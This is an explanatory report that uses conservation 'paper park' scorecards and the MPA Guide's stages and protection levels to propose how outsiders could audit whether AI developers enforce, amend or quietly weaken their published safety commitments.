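# Paper parks and AI safety commitments: using conservation scorecards to check whether promises are enforced

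## What a paper park is and why the idea bears on AI safety promises

A paper park is an area of land or sea that is legally protected but has little or no management or enforcement. Logging, hunting or fishing goes on inside it much as before. Over about 25 years, conservationists have built scorecards to distinguish paper parks from parks that are actually managed, and have tested whether the scores predict anything. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now publish safety promises, and anyone who wants to know whether a company keeps them has much the same problem.

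### Protected areas and paper parks

The standard definition of a protected area, set by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) and printed in its journal issue *PARKS 20.2*, is a clearly defined space that is "recognised, dedicated and managed" by legal or other effective means for the long-term conservation of nature. Because the definition includes management, an area that nobody manages is, strictly speaking, not a protected area, whatever its legal status.

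IUCN's *Threats to Forest Protected Areas* (1999), a study for an alliance of the World Bank and the conservation group WWF, first formally defined a "paper park" as a legally established area where experts judge current protection too weak to halt degradation. The study drew on a survey of ten forest countries, in which only 1% of forest protected areas counted as secure. It also reported that some park managers resented the label because they had worked hard to win legal protection. Their objection had some merit, since legal status alone can keep large companies out of a forest. Some parks without staff also stay in good condition because they are remote, so the label describes the effort put into protection rather than the condition of the forest.

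A recent preprint, *A framework for identifying paper parks*, proposes a narrower test, under which a site is a paper park only if management has been absent for at least five years. This separates parks that have no staff and need a budget from parks whose rangers patrol the wrong places and need a better plan. Mongabay's *How to flip a paper park* (2023) also distinguishes parks with overly permissive rules from parks where people ignore the rules. Under permissive rules, a trawler hauling its net across a reef may be breaking no law, so an observer who sees it has to check the rules to know which problem the park has.

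Estimates of how many parks exist only on paper vary with the definition. Mongabay's *New index identifies marine reserves that are protected in theory only* (2023) put the share at 30% of 184 marine areas, most of which ban fishing outright. MPA News' *Paper parks* gives estimates as high as 80 to 90% for some countries.

### Why declaring protection is cheaper than enforcing it

A government gets credit for a park as soon as it declares one. International targets encourage this because area is easy to count. In 2018 the European Union announced that it had met a global target of protecting 10% of its seas, two years early. In a report for the campaign group Oceana, *Unmanaged = Unprotected*, Perry, Blanco and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the target had called for effective conservation, but the EU had counted designations. Most countries have since agreed to protect 30% of land and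 sea by 2030, and the preprint on paper parks warns that the new target could reward governments for creating more of them.

WildAid's *Looks Good on Paper* explains that once a marine park is designated, it needs a management plan, money for rangers and arrangements to keep it running for decades. In 2006, IUCN guidelines on evaluating parks put the cost of a well-run global park system at US$45 billion a year, about seven times the US$6.5 billion actually being spent. Those figures are 20 years old, but the European Court of Auditors' *Marine protected areas* (2026) raises a similar concern. It notes that EU money often goes to pilot projects and research, which leaves running costs to be covered from other sources.

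Enforcement also creates opposition, because a skipper loses a fishing ground when a patrol boat turns him back, not when a ministry draws a line on a chart. Where several countries fish the same site, EU governments may have to negotiate the restrictions among themselves, which the auditors describe as a complex and lengthy process. *Fishing groups challenge EU marine protection report* (Strong, 2026) covers two industry bodies' replies to the audit. They want success to be measured by ecological results rather than by the size of parks or the number of restrictions, and they reject the suggestion that few conservation measures for fisheries have appeared since 2013. They are surely right about results. But the measures they cite, such as fisheries control law and multiannual plans, govern EU fishing in general, so they are weak evidence that the parks themselves receive any particular protection.

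### The European example

Perry and colleagues examined 3,449 marine sites in Natura 2000, the EU's main network of protected areas, which then included British waters. They overlaid the site boundaries on 2018 maps of 13 activities, including fishing, dredging, shipping and oil drilling. Nearly three-quarters of the sites contained at least one of these activities. This is a broad test, since a shipping lane or a submarine cable counts as a threat and the researchers did not try to measure damage.

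Their narrower test, which is more informative, covered the 1,945 sites that governments had designated at least partly to protect seabed habitats such as reefs, sandbanks and seagrass. In 510 of these, the researchers found fishing with gear known to damage the habitats being protected. Those 510 sites were mostly large and made up 86% of the area meant for habitat protection. Oceana's press release, *New study reveals extent of European marine paper parks* (2020), says that damaging gear affects 86% of the network intended to protect habitats, which is easy to misread because a site counts in full even if boats trawl only one corner of it.

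The team also checked 43 of the largest sites and found official records of a management plan for 47% of them. Four-fifths of those plans were generally incomplete, often lacking deadlines, provision for surveillance, or any mention of a major threat such as fishing.

Six years later, in October 2026, the EU's auditors reported that about 14% of EU waters had protected status and less than 1% had strict protection, which at sea generally means no fishing, mining or dredging. The 2030 goals are 30% protected and 10% strictly protected. A site can still be designated without any restriction on what people do there, and the EU has no common classification of how strict each site is, although scientists published one for marine areas, the MPA Guide, in 2021. *Audit says Europe's marine protected areas failing as 2030 deadline looms* (Carver, 2026) reports the auditors' finding that apparent fishing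 activity is 72% higher inside Natura 2000 sites than in other European waters, and that about 85% of it uses gear that touches the bottom. Designation has therefore not kept trawlers out, though the higher figure does not show that protection attracts them, since the sites may simply lie where the fish are.

Since 18 November 2025, the EU has banned bottom-contact fishing gear from parts of the Dogger Bank, a large sandbank in the North Sea, according to the European Commission's *EU takes action to protect sensitive habitats in the Dogger Bank* (2025). Britain, now outside the EU, has a record that is also patchy. In *Porpoises and puffins impacted by bottom trawlers*, Montague reported in July 2026 that no British protected area for whales, dolphins or porpoises is closed to bottom trawling across its whole site.

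### The six elements of management

To judge whether anyone is running a park, conservationists mostly use a framework that IUCN first published in 2000. It divides management into six elements, each with a plain question to answer. Most of the questions below follow the wording of a training presentation from the International Coral Reef Initiative (ICRI, 2019). Two of the examples come from *Sinking ambition* (Carr, 2026), a commentary on the 2026 audit for the Irish Wildlife Trust, and *Measuring impact of protected area management interventions* (Coad, Leverington and colleagues, 2015), a review of park scorecards.

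| Element | Question | Park example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Where are we now? What is valuable here, and what threatens it? | Acid rain threatens Tatra Mountains National Park in Slovakia (IUCN, 1999). |
| Planning | Where do we want to be? | None of the 15 Irish marine sites in the EU audit had a management plan (Carr). |
| Inputs | What do we need? | In 12 West African parks, researchers compared budgets and staffing with the presence of lions (Coad and colleagues). |
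| Processes | How do we go about it? | At Los Roques National Park off Venezuela, a site of illegal fishing, the issue is whether wardens patrol and catch offenders (Mongabay). |
| Outputs | What were the results? | On the Dogger Bank, parts of the site are now closed to bottom-contact gear (European Commission). |
| Outcomes | What did we achieve? | Virtually all the US national parks in one study had lost species since their creation (IUCN, 2006). |

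Each element depends on the one before it. Knowledge of the threats should shape the plan, and the plan should determine the budget. The budget pays for patrols, the patrols turn boats away, and the fish should then recover. Officials can complete the planning step at a desk, but from inputs onward somebody has to spend money and go out on the water, and paper parks usually fail at that point.

Counting the fish or the lions would be simpler than assessing management, but it is a poor substitute because outcomes are slow to appear and depend on much else. The American parks lost species although they had managers, and a remote forest can thrive without any. Most scorecards therefore mainly assess management. The most widely used, the Management Effectiveness Tracking Tool (METT), had a single indicator for biological outcomes when Coad and colleagues reviewed it. This makes a scorecard quick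 to fill in but risks giving good marks to an actively managed park where the wildlife is disappearing.

### What AI developers promise

In this report, an AI developer is a company that trains and releases advanced AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its safety commitments are public statements about what it will or will not do to limit risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

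In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, the first major set made to a government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no mechanism to check whether the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the commitments. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses before release ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, guard unreleased models against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and use AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

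A second set came out of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and said they would have safety frameworks in place by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own document naming dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the logic, which is that if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks by the middle of 2024. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 as publishing theirs around the time of the French summit.

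Legislators have since begun to make such documents compulsory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules abroad, finds a shared requirement that developers implement a safety framework and keep it up to date. California's SB 53 is one such law. The laws that passed tend to mirror what the industry was already doing, and developers still write much of the content of their frameworks. This resembles a park that has legal status but whose main user drafted most of the rules.

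### A promise that nobody outside can see being kept

One AI safety promise is to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the files has the model. Under the White House commitments, companies said they would secure unreleased weights, watch for insider threats and limit access to staff who need it. A company could publish that promise, leave the files open to hundreds of employees and hire nobody to watch them. Its web page would look the same as that of a company that kept the promise.

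Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on this promise from public documents, using information up to the end of 2024. The companies averaged 17%, against 53% across all eight commitments, and 11 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Some of the 11 barely develop models of their own, and a company may have good security reasons to keep quiet about its defences. The zeros may therefore include both careful and careless companies, and the public record does not show which are which.

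AI safety commitments, like parks, are easier to announce than to maintain. Publishing a commitment takes some drafting and immediately earns goodwill from governments, while keeping it takes security staff, months of testing and sometimes a delayed release while competitors press on. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies that write their own rules and assess their own performance will predictably let standards slip under that pressure, even if nobody involved is negligent. Her article is an opinion piece, but it describes the same incentive that leaves a marine park without a patrol boat.

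The finer distinctions between parks also apply to AI safety commitments. Some commitments are worded so loosely that almost any conduct would satisfy them, like a park that permits trawling. Others are strict in writing but ignored in practice. A developer whose models are too weak to trigger its own safeguards is in a similar position to the remote forest, since it hasn't broken its commitments but no one yet knows whether it would keep them.

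Conservationists can get some of their evidence more easily than people checking AI safety promises. Perry and colleagues could map fishing across a continent's seas using existing data on where boats fish, without asking any park managers. Outsiders have no comparable data on who opens a file of model weights or which safety tests a company skipped the week before a launch.

The comparison between paper parks and AI safety commitments appears to be new. Neither conservation scientists nor the people who score AI companies seem to have made it in print. It is worth making because it raises the question of how an outsider could tell whether a company enforces a promise or has only published it.

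## Writing down what was promised and tracking how it changes

An audit of safety commitments begins with a list of them. Conservationists already keep a global list of parks, and its gaps suggest that a complete list of commitments will be hard to compile.

### What the global list of parks leaves out

The World Database on Protected Areas, a joint project of the UN Environment Programme and IUCN, supplies the official figures for progress towards international targets. In November 2025 it held 303,773 protected areas in 244 countries and territories, according to the website that publishes it (Protected Planet, 2025). Governments report their own sites. *Ocean protection quality is lagging behind quantity* (Pike, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2024) explains that a government has to give only a site's name, designation, location, area, legal status and the year it gained that status. It can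 leave out the boundaries, the body in charge and whether the site bans fishing.

Many governments submit incomplete records to the database. Over a third of marine records lack a management category, IUCN's label for the purpose of a site, and 89.2% do not state whether fishing is banned. Readers therefore cannot tell from the database how much of the sea is closed to fishing. Its managers must also include every marine site that a government has legally designated, so a site whose rules are not yet in force counts as much towards the total as a patrolled reserve.

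Some entries are out of date. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia’s protected areas*, a 2026 study, checked the Ethiopian records and added 13 sites. It removed 12 that had lost their legal protection, two that had merged into other parks and one duplicate.

A list of AI safety commitments would have the same faults if it recorded only which companies have a safety framework. Whoever compiles it has to go through the companies' documents clause by clause and leave a visible blank wherever a company hasn't specified something. The 89.2% figure shows why these blanks are worth counting.

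### Splitting a framework into testable clauses

Safety frameworks mix promises with background, reasoning and hopes. For each sentence that commits the company to something, the auditor writes down who must do what, to which models, by when, and what record would show that they did it. A sentence with three duties becomes three entries.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, is good material for practice because its clauses vary in how easily outsiders can check them. Anthropic promises to publish a "Risk Report" every three to six months covering all its publicly released models, and anyone can check the publication dates. It also promises to share the full report with at least 200 employees. That is just as precise, but the evidence is inside the company, so an outsider would have to ask for it. Elsewhere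 Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development to make its models safer, even where it has not promised to pause. Probably no record could prove that it had failed to do this, because the clause only commits it to considering a pause.

Other clauses look firm but let the company decide whether they apply. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, but its own leadership judges whether each condition is met. Whether a model is "highly capable" depends on a threshold for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic revised that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and each revision also changed when outside review is required. The inventory therefore has to include definitions as well as promises.

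The list of promises also has to cover more than one document. Anthropic keeps its safety goals in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals, not hard commitments. They belong on the list, marked with that weaker status.

### Three promises from an invented developer

Suppose that an invented developer called Larkmoor, which sells a coding assistant, has published three promises:

- "We will not release models with dangerous cyber capabilities until appropriate safeguards are in place."
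- "We will protect our model weights with strong security."
- "We will devote a tenth of our computing power to safety research."

The promise about cyber capabilities is a release gate, a rule that a model can't be released until it has passed stated tests and its safeguards are in place. But Larkmoor has not stated any tests. The table compares Larkmoor's wording with a version that an outsider could check.

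| Question | Larkmoor's wording | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | "We" | The security testing team runs the tests, and the chief safety officer signs the release. |
| Must do what? | Have "appropriate safeguards" | Hold the model back until outside testers have spent ten working days attacking its misuse filters and found no reliable way past them. |
| To which models? | Those with "dangerous cyber capabilities" | Any model that breaks into at least three of ten simulated company networks. |
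| When? | Before "release" | Before anyone outside the company, or more than 50 people inside it, can use the model. |
| What record? | None | A public page, dated on or before release day, with the scores, the testers' names and the date of the signature. |

The numbers are only examples, but with numbers, two people looking at the same record should agree on whether Larkmoor kept its word. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's graded review of nine AI companies, found that thresholds in real frameworks are rarely quantitative. The limit on use by staff matters because a company can use a model widely before selling it. The same review reports that external testing at OpenAI finished only after a period of broad internal use.

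A reasonable objection to fixing tests in advance is that they go out of date. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests from its policy in October 2024, arguing that they might miss new risks or prove too cautious. Larkmoor could address this by reserving the right to replace its ten networks, as long as it publishes the new test before running it on the model, so that it can't choose the test after seeing the score.

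The rewritten version is for finding gaps, and marking Larkmoor down for breaking promises it never published would be unfair. The auditor can send the company the right-hand column, ask which parts it accepts, and leave the rest blank.

Larkmoor's other promises need the same treatment. "Strong security" for model weights means little until the company names the attackers it intends to stop and the number of people who have access. The promise of a tenth of its computing power can't be tested until Larkmoor says what total it means. It could be a tenth of the chips Larkmoor owned on the day it made the promise or a tenth of the computing power it uses each year, and in a fast-growing company these are very different amounts. Larkmoor also hasn't said whether building a safety filter for a commercial product counts as research.

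### How governments roll back protection

Even a careful inventory goes out of date when the people who made the promises change them. Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, distinguish three kinds of legal rollback. Downgrading loosens the restrictions on what people may do in a protected area, downsizing shrinks the area, and degazettement ends its legal protection. All three change the law, whereas in a paper park the law stays the same but nobody enforces it.

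PADDDtracker, a public database named after the initials of the three terms, counts more than 4,400 rollbacks in 74 countries between 1892 and 2020. They affected an area nearly the size of India. Governments enacted 77% of them after 2000, and 61% were related to industrial uses such as mining, oil and gas, large-scale farming and infrastructure. In a more recent rollback, President Trump signed a proclamation in June 2026 reopening about half a million square miles of ocean in and around three Pacific marine monuments to commercial fishing, according to Terra Daily's *Trump reinstates commercial fishing in protected Pacific waters*.

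The number of rollbacks can be a poor measure of the damage. Golden Kroner and colleagues documented 269 in the United States, but 186 of those came from a single 2016 regulation that let Native American tribes gather plants for traditional purposes, provided this did no significant ecological harm. Bolivia has had rollbacks in only 5% of its protected areas, compared with 85% in Colombia. One reason is that Bolivia permits extraction in certain parks from the day it creates them, so a new oil permit there does not count as a rollback.

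Worldwide, governments later reversed 24% of the rollbacks, which anyone comparing only a park's first and latest legal status would miss. In Brazil, protected areas that had already lost more forest were more likely to shrink or lose their protection. Governments there seem more willing to abandon promises they are already failing to keep.

These categories fit AI safety commitments fairly well. Anthropic's changelog and its earlier policy supply an example of each.

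| Rollback | In a park | In Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrading | Looser rules | In July 2026 Anthropic cut the guaranteed readership of full Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. |
| Downsizing | A smaller area | In May 2025 it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to apply. |
| Degazettement | No legal protection | In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. |

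Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For the change on insiders, it argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. Some amendments have strengthened the policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The number of amendments, like the number of park rollbacks, is therefore a poor measure of how the policy has changed, and each amendment has to be read.

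### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was less direct, saying that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit the company to following those recommendations on its own.

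In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible, particularly security against the most capable states. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

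The difficulty with the tests is real, and an auditor would face it too. The argument from competition is a weaker reason for withdrawing a promise, because a pledge to pause unilaterally matters most when competitors do not pause. Anthropic says it also recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the later requirements by itself, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by then.

Two conditional promises to delay remain. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it cannot yet make a strong case that the risks are contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong protections and its own fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has weak protections.

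On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced a public statement against the company in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while promoting it to investors, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026). The signatories include AI safety researchers and people who want AI development to go as fast as possible.

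*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic published the new policy with a date and a long explanation. But the explanation never uses the word "pause", and the changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences that call it a comprehensive rewrite and link to the explanation. A reader who relied on those two documents could easily miss that the pledge had been removed.

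Twelve days later, Anthropic did slow down. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept delay, but the inventory should list the delay as conduct rather than a kept promise because it was voluntary.

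In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger limits. One reviewer wrote that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The finding is therefore worth checking, which anyone can do by comparing the old and new frameworks.

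### Broken, amended or too vague to break

An auditor needs to keep three cases apart, though critics often call every retreat a broken promise. Suppose Larkmoor has adopted the testable version of its release gate, and its new model breaks into five of the ten networks. If it releases the model without outside testing, it has broken its promise. If it first raises the limit from three networks to seven, publishes the change and then releases the model, it has amended the promise without breaking any rule, though its customers have less protection than before. Under the original wording, with its "appropriate safeguards", Larkmoor could have released the model with almost any filter and, like Bolivia's parks, kept a clean record, because it had promised too little for anyone to prove a breach.

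Whether a company broke a promise can depend on the order of events. If Larkmoor releases the model on Monday and raises the limit on Thursday, it broke its promise on Monday. A similar issue arose over commercial fishing in a Pacific marine monument. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Reignites Commercial Fishing Proposal for Pacific Marine Monument* (2026), conservation groups won a lawsuit in 2025 that halted the fishing, after arguing that the fisheries agency had not followed the lawful process for changing the rules. In November 2026 the administration proposed a formal rule to allow the fishing. The effect on the fish would be much the same, but this time the government would have changed the rules first.

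A company's own amendment procedure is the closest thing a voluntary framework has to a lawful process. Changes to Anthropic's policy need approval from its board, which must first consult the Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish changes to their frameworks.

By this test, Anthropic amended its pause pledge rather than breaking it. The company says it acted before reaching the higher levels of danger, and it had always said that the policy would change. But the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the commitments as broken. They have a point about what such pledges are worth, since a promise designed for hard circumstances offers little protection if the company can withdraw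 it as those circumstances approach. An audit should therefore report an amendment as prominently as a breach, and note how close the old promise was to taking effect when the company changed it.

### Keeping dated copies

Drawing any of these distinctions requires the old text. Park researchers have run into this problem because newer versions of the world database lack many or all of the protected areas in China and India. Two 2026 studies, *Protected areas on international borders show uneven conservation outcomes* and *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas*, had to fill the gap with copies from 2018.

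AI safety frameworks change faster than most parks do. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. It promises to keep its past roadmaps online, but for the policy itself it promises only the current version and a changelog. Auditors should save their own copy of every version on the day it appears, along with any announcement explaining it, and compare it line by line with the previous version. They can then record whether the company strengthened, weakened, removed or kept each clause, and judge each model release against the version in force that day.

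## Placing each promise on a scale from announced to enforced

A dated list of promises does not show how far a company has got with each one. The same wording can describe a safeguard that a chief executive mentioned once at a conference or one that staff check every week. Marine scientists had the same problem with parks, so 42 experts wrote the MPA Guide, which classifies marine protected areas.

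### Four stages of a marine park

*The MPA Guide* (Grorud-Colvert, Sullivan-Stack and colleagues) gives each protected area two separate ratings. The stage of establishment measures how far the authorities have got in setting the area up. The level of protection depends on how much harmful activity goes on inside it. Large parks often have several zones with different rules, and each zone gets its own ratings.

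Each stage has minimum criteria. The user manual, The MPA Guide (2023), illustrates them with real sites as they stood in January 2023.

| Stage | Minimum criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed or committed | Somebody has formally announced a plan to protect a particular site, without being bound by it. | Weddell Sea, Antarctica: the EU and its members proposed a park of over two million square kilometres in 2016. |
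| Designated | The site has legal status, boundaries, stated goals and a process for deciding which uses to allow. | Aldabra Group, Seychelles: a legal marine park whose managers were still writing its plan. |
| Implemented | A plan regulates activities, a body exists to run the site, and users know the rules. | Niue Moana Mahu, in the Pacific: regulations passed in 2020, but no active monitoring yet. |
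| Actively managed | Managers monitor the site, work with local communities, review their own performance and adjust. | Papahānaumokuākea, Hawaii: seven agencies manage it together and review progress periodically. |

According to Grorud-Colvert and colleagues, protection begins only at implementation, and people often call an area that stays at the designated stage for a long time a paper park. This stage can last for many years. Sullivan-Stack, Ahmadia and colleagues report in *Assessments of expected MPA outcomes can inform and improve biodiversity conservation* that officials began work in 2009 on a management plan for the Mariana Trench monument in the Pacific and published it in June 2024.

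Parks do not always pass through the stages in order. The manual allows for sites that skip a stage or go backwards after a change of government. Sullivan-Stack and colleagues describe Tallurutiup Imanga in the Canadian Arctic, which Canada has counted towards its conservation target since 2019. When they wrote, the area had no legal designation or regulations, but an agreement with the Inuit was already funding Indigenous guardians to look after it. A company's security team may likewise do careful work that no published policy requires.

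### Four levels of protection

The level of protection depends on seven kinds of activity: mining and drilling, dredging and dumping, anchoring, infrastructure, aquaculture, fishing, and activities that remove nothing, such as diving. A fully protected area allows no extraction, a highly protected area allows only light extraction, and a lightly protected area allows moderate extraction. A minimally protected area allows a great deal of extraction but still gives nature some benefit. Areas with activities such as mining or industrial fishing fall below these four levels, in a category called "incompatible with the conservation of nature".

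An assessor finds the level by working through a decision tree. The assessor first asks whether the rules allow mining or drilling. If they do, the area is incompatible with conservation and the assessment ends. If not, the assessor asks about dredging and dumping. Occasional dredging for a specific purpose rules out the top two levels, so the area can be lightly protected at best. The assessor then asks about each remaining activity.

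A highly protected area can have up to five kinds of selective, low-impact fishing gear, and a lightly protected area up to ten. More than ten makes the area minimally protected. Fishing with towed or dragged gear from boats longer than 12 metres counts as industrial, which makes the area incompatible with conservation.

Each answer can lower the rating or leave it unchanged but cannot raise it, so a ban on mining cannot make up for trawling. For example, the federal and state governments actively manage the Hawaiian Islands Humpback Whale sanctuary and prohibit mining, dredging, dumping and most aquaculture there. But boats anchor on its coral reefs, and people fish there with more than ten kinds of gear, including longlines, so the manual rates it as minimally protected.

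The assessor is supposed to rate what actually happens, regardless of what is written in the management plan. If the water is too deep for anchoring, the assessor answers "no" to the anchoring question, even if no rule forbids anchoring. For sites at the proposed or designated stage, assessors usually leave the level blank because the rules are not yet in force.

### The 100 largest marine parks

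Pike and colleagues applied the MPA Guide to the 100 largest marine protected areas in the world database. These cover 7.3% of the ocean and make up 89% of the marine area that governments report as protected. The team divided them into 203 zones and collected laws, management plans and research on each. Outside experts who knew the areas checked the ratings for 165 zones, or 81%.

The table gives the results in millions of square kilometres. None of the area came out as minimally protected.

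| Level | Proposed or designated | Implemented | Actively managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully or highly protected | – | 2.23 | 7.20 |
| Lightly protected | – | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Incompatible with conservation | – | 3.05 | 6.67 |
| Unknown or not yet assessable | 6.69 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 6.69 | 5.39 | 14.30 |

About a quarter of the total area was not yet implemented, slightly more than a third was incompatible with conservation, and slightly more than a third was fully or highly protected.

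The actively managed column is the most useful one for an auditor. In that column, 47% of the area was incompatible with conservation, mainly because of industrial fishing. An auditor who checked only for staff, monitoring and regular reviews would have approved all of it. Checking only the rules could also mislead, since more than two million square kilometres had strict rules but no evidence of active management.

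Pike and colleagues based the "incompatible" classification on IUCN guidance and did not measure damage in each zone. They say that no evidence shows industrial fishing to be compatible with conservation, but call for more research on its effects in remote waters. Some of their stage ratings also involved judgement. For example, they rated the Chagos park in the Indian Ocean as unimplemented because of the unresolved dispute over the islanders' forced removal, which has little to do with whether boats fish there.

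The survey also tested whether a park's official purpose indicates how well it is protected. Governments can report sites under IUCN's strictest categories, such as "strict nature reserve" or "national park", but only about a third of the area they had reported this way was fully or highly protected.

National surveys show that the two ratings can differ widely. Sullivan-Stack and colleagues report that Indonesia actively managed 39% of its marine park area, a high share, but that most of the area with a known level was minimally protected. In Greece, fewer than 10% of more than 150 designated sites had official regulations. In South Africa, all the mainland marine parks were at least implemented and about 70% of their area was fully or highly protected, although shortages of money and staff threatened the results. MPAtlas' *Global MPA map*, which tracks protection worldwide, still uses the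 same stages and levels in 2026.

### Whether better ratings mean more fish

A classification is useful to an auditor only if it is related to results. Horta e Costa, de Benito-Abelló and colleagues (2025), in *Marine protected areas stage of establishment and level of protection*, tested this by pooling 49 published studies that counted fish inside protected areas and in unprotected water nearby. The studies covered 123 areas or zones, 84 actively managed and 39 only implemented. Actively managed sites needed evidence of monitoring and adequate surveillance. Some of the implemented sites had reports of illegal fishing.

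The researchers expressed each comparison as a log-ratio, the natural logarithm of the amount of fish inside divided by the amount outside. Zero means no difference, and a negative number means fewer fish inside. For the number of fish in actively managed areas, the average log-ratio was 0.53, which converts back to a ratio like this:

ln(inside ÷ outside) = 0.53, so inside ÷ outside = e^0.53 ≈ 1.7

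Actively managed areas had 1.7 times as many fish per unit of area as nearby waters, and 2.8 times the biomass (the total weight of fish). Areas that were implemented but not actively managed showed no significant difference on either measure.

Combining stage with level gives a more detailed picture.

| Level | Only implemented | Actively managed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully protected | More fish, similar biomass | More fish, more biomass |
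| Highly protected | No significant difference | More fish, more biomass |
| Lightly protected | Fewer fish, no gain in biomass | Similar numbers, more biomass |
| Minimally protected | Fewer fish, less biomass | Similar numbers, too few sites to judge biomass |

Strict rules helped a little even without active management, but only where they banned extraction completely. One likely reason is that a total ban is easier to police than a limit on gear, because any boat with a net in the water is breaking it. Parks with weak rules and weak management had fewer fish inside than outside. Horta e Costa and colleagues suggest that fishing may be heavier inside these parks because governments often place them in rich waters that also attract fishing boats.

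These results support the scale, but the study has several limitations. All 123 sites were at least implemented, so it did not test the classic paper park. Only eight sites were minimally protected. Most of the sites were near the coast, and the researchers looked only at species that people fish. They judged the level of protection mostly from published rules, and where they found no information about an activity, they assumed it was banned or had little impact.

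It is also hard to tell how much of the difference management caused. Few of the original studies had counts from before the park existed, so some sites may have had more fish from the start. Older and larger actively managed parks did better, but the sample was too small to separate the effects of stage, level, age and size. The two stages differ more clearly in biomass than in fish numbers, where the margins of error overlap. But the researchers' checks found signs of a biased sample in the biomass data. Several of the researchers had helped write the MPA Guide, so a test by an unconnected team would be useful.

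### The four stages for an AI promise

The park stages carry over to AI promises with small changes of name. What matters is the evidence for each one.

| Stage | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Announced | A dated public statement, such as a blog post, a speech or a pledge at a summit |
| Adopted | A policy that the company's leadership has formally approved, with a named person responsible for it |
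| In force | A working control that somebody can demonstrate, and staff who know the rule |
| Actively enforced | Records over time of monitoring, of requests or releases refused, and of breaches found and corrected |

A promise in a published safety framework normally counts as adopted if somebody is responsible for it. A legal duty alone does not move it further along the scale. California's SB 53 carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but a park can also have legal protection that nobody enforces.

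The same review gives an example of a promise that was adopted but evidently not in force for one release. xAI had committed in its framework to share its model evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

Many promises in safety frameworks are if-then commitments, so the auditor should rate the "if" and the "then" separately. A company may test every model for dangerous capabilities, which puts the "if" in force, but not yet have built the safeguards that a bad result would require. Those safeguards could be needed soon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a threshold.

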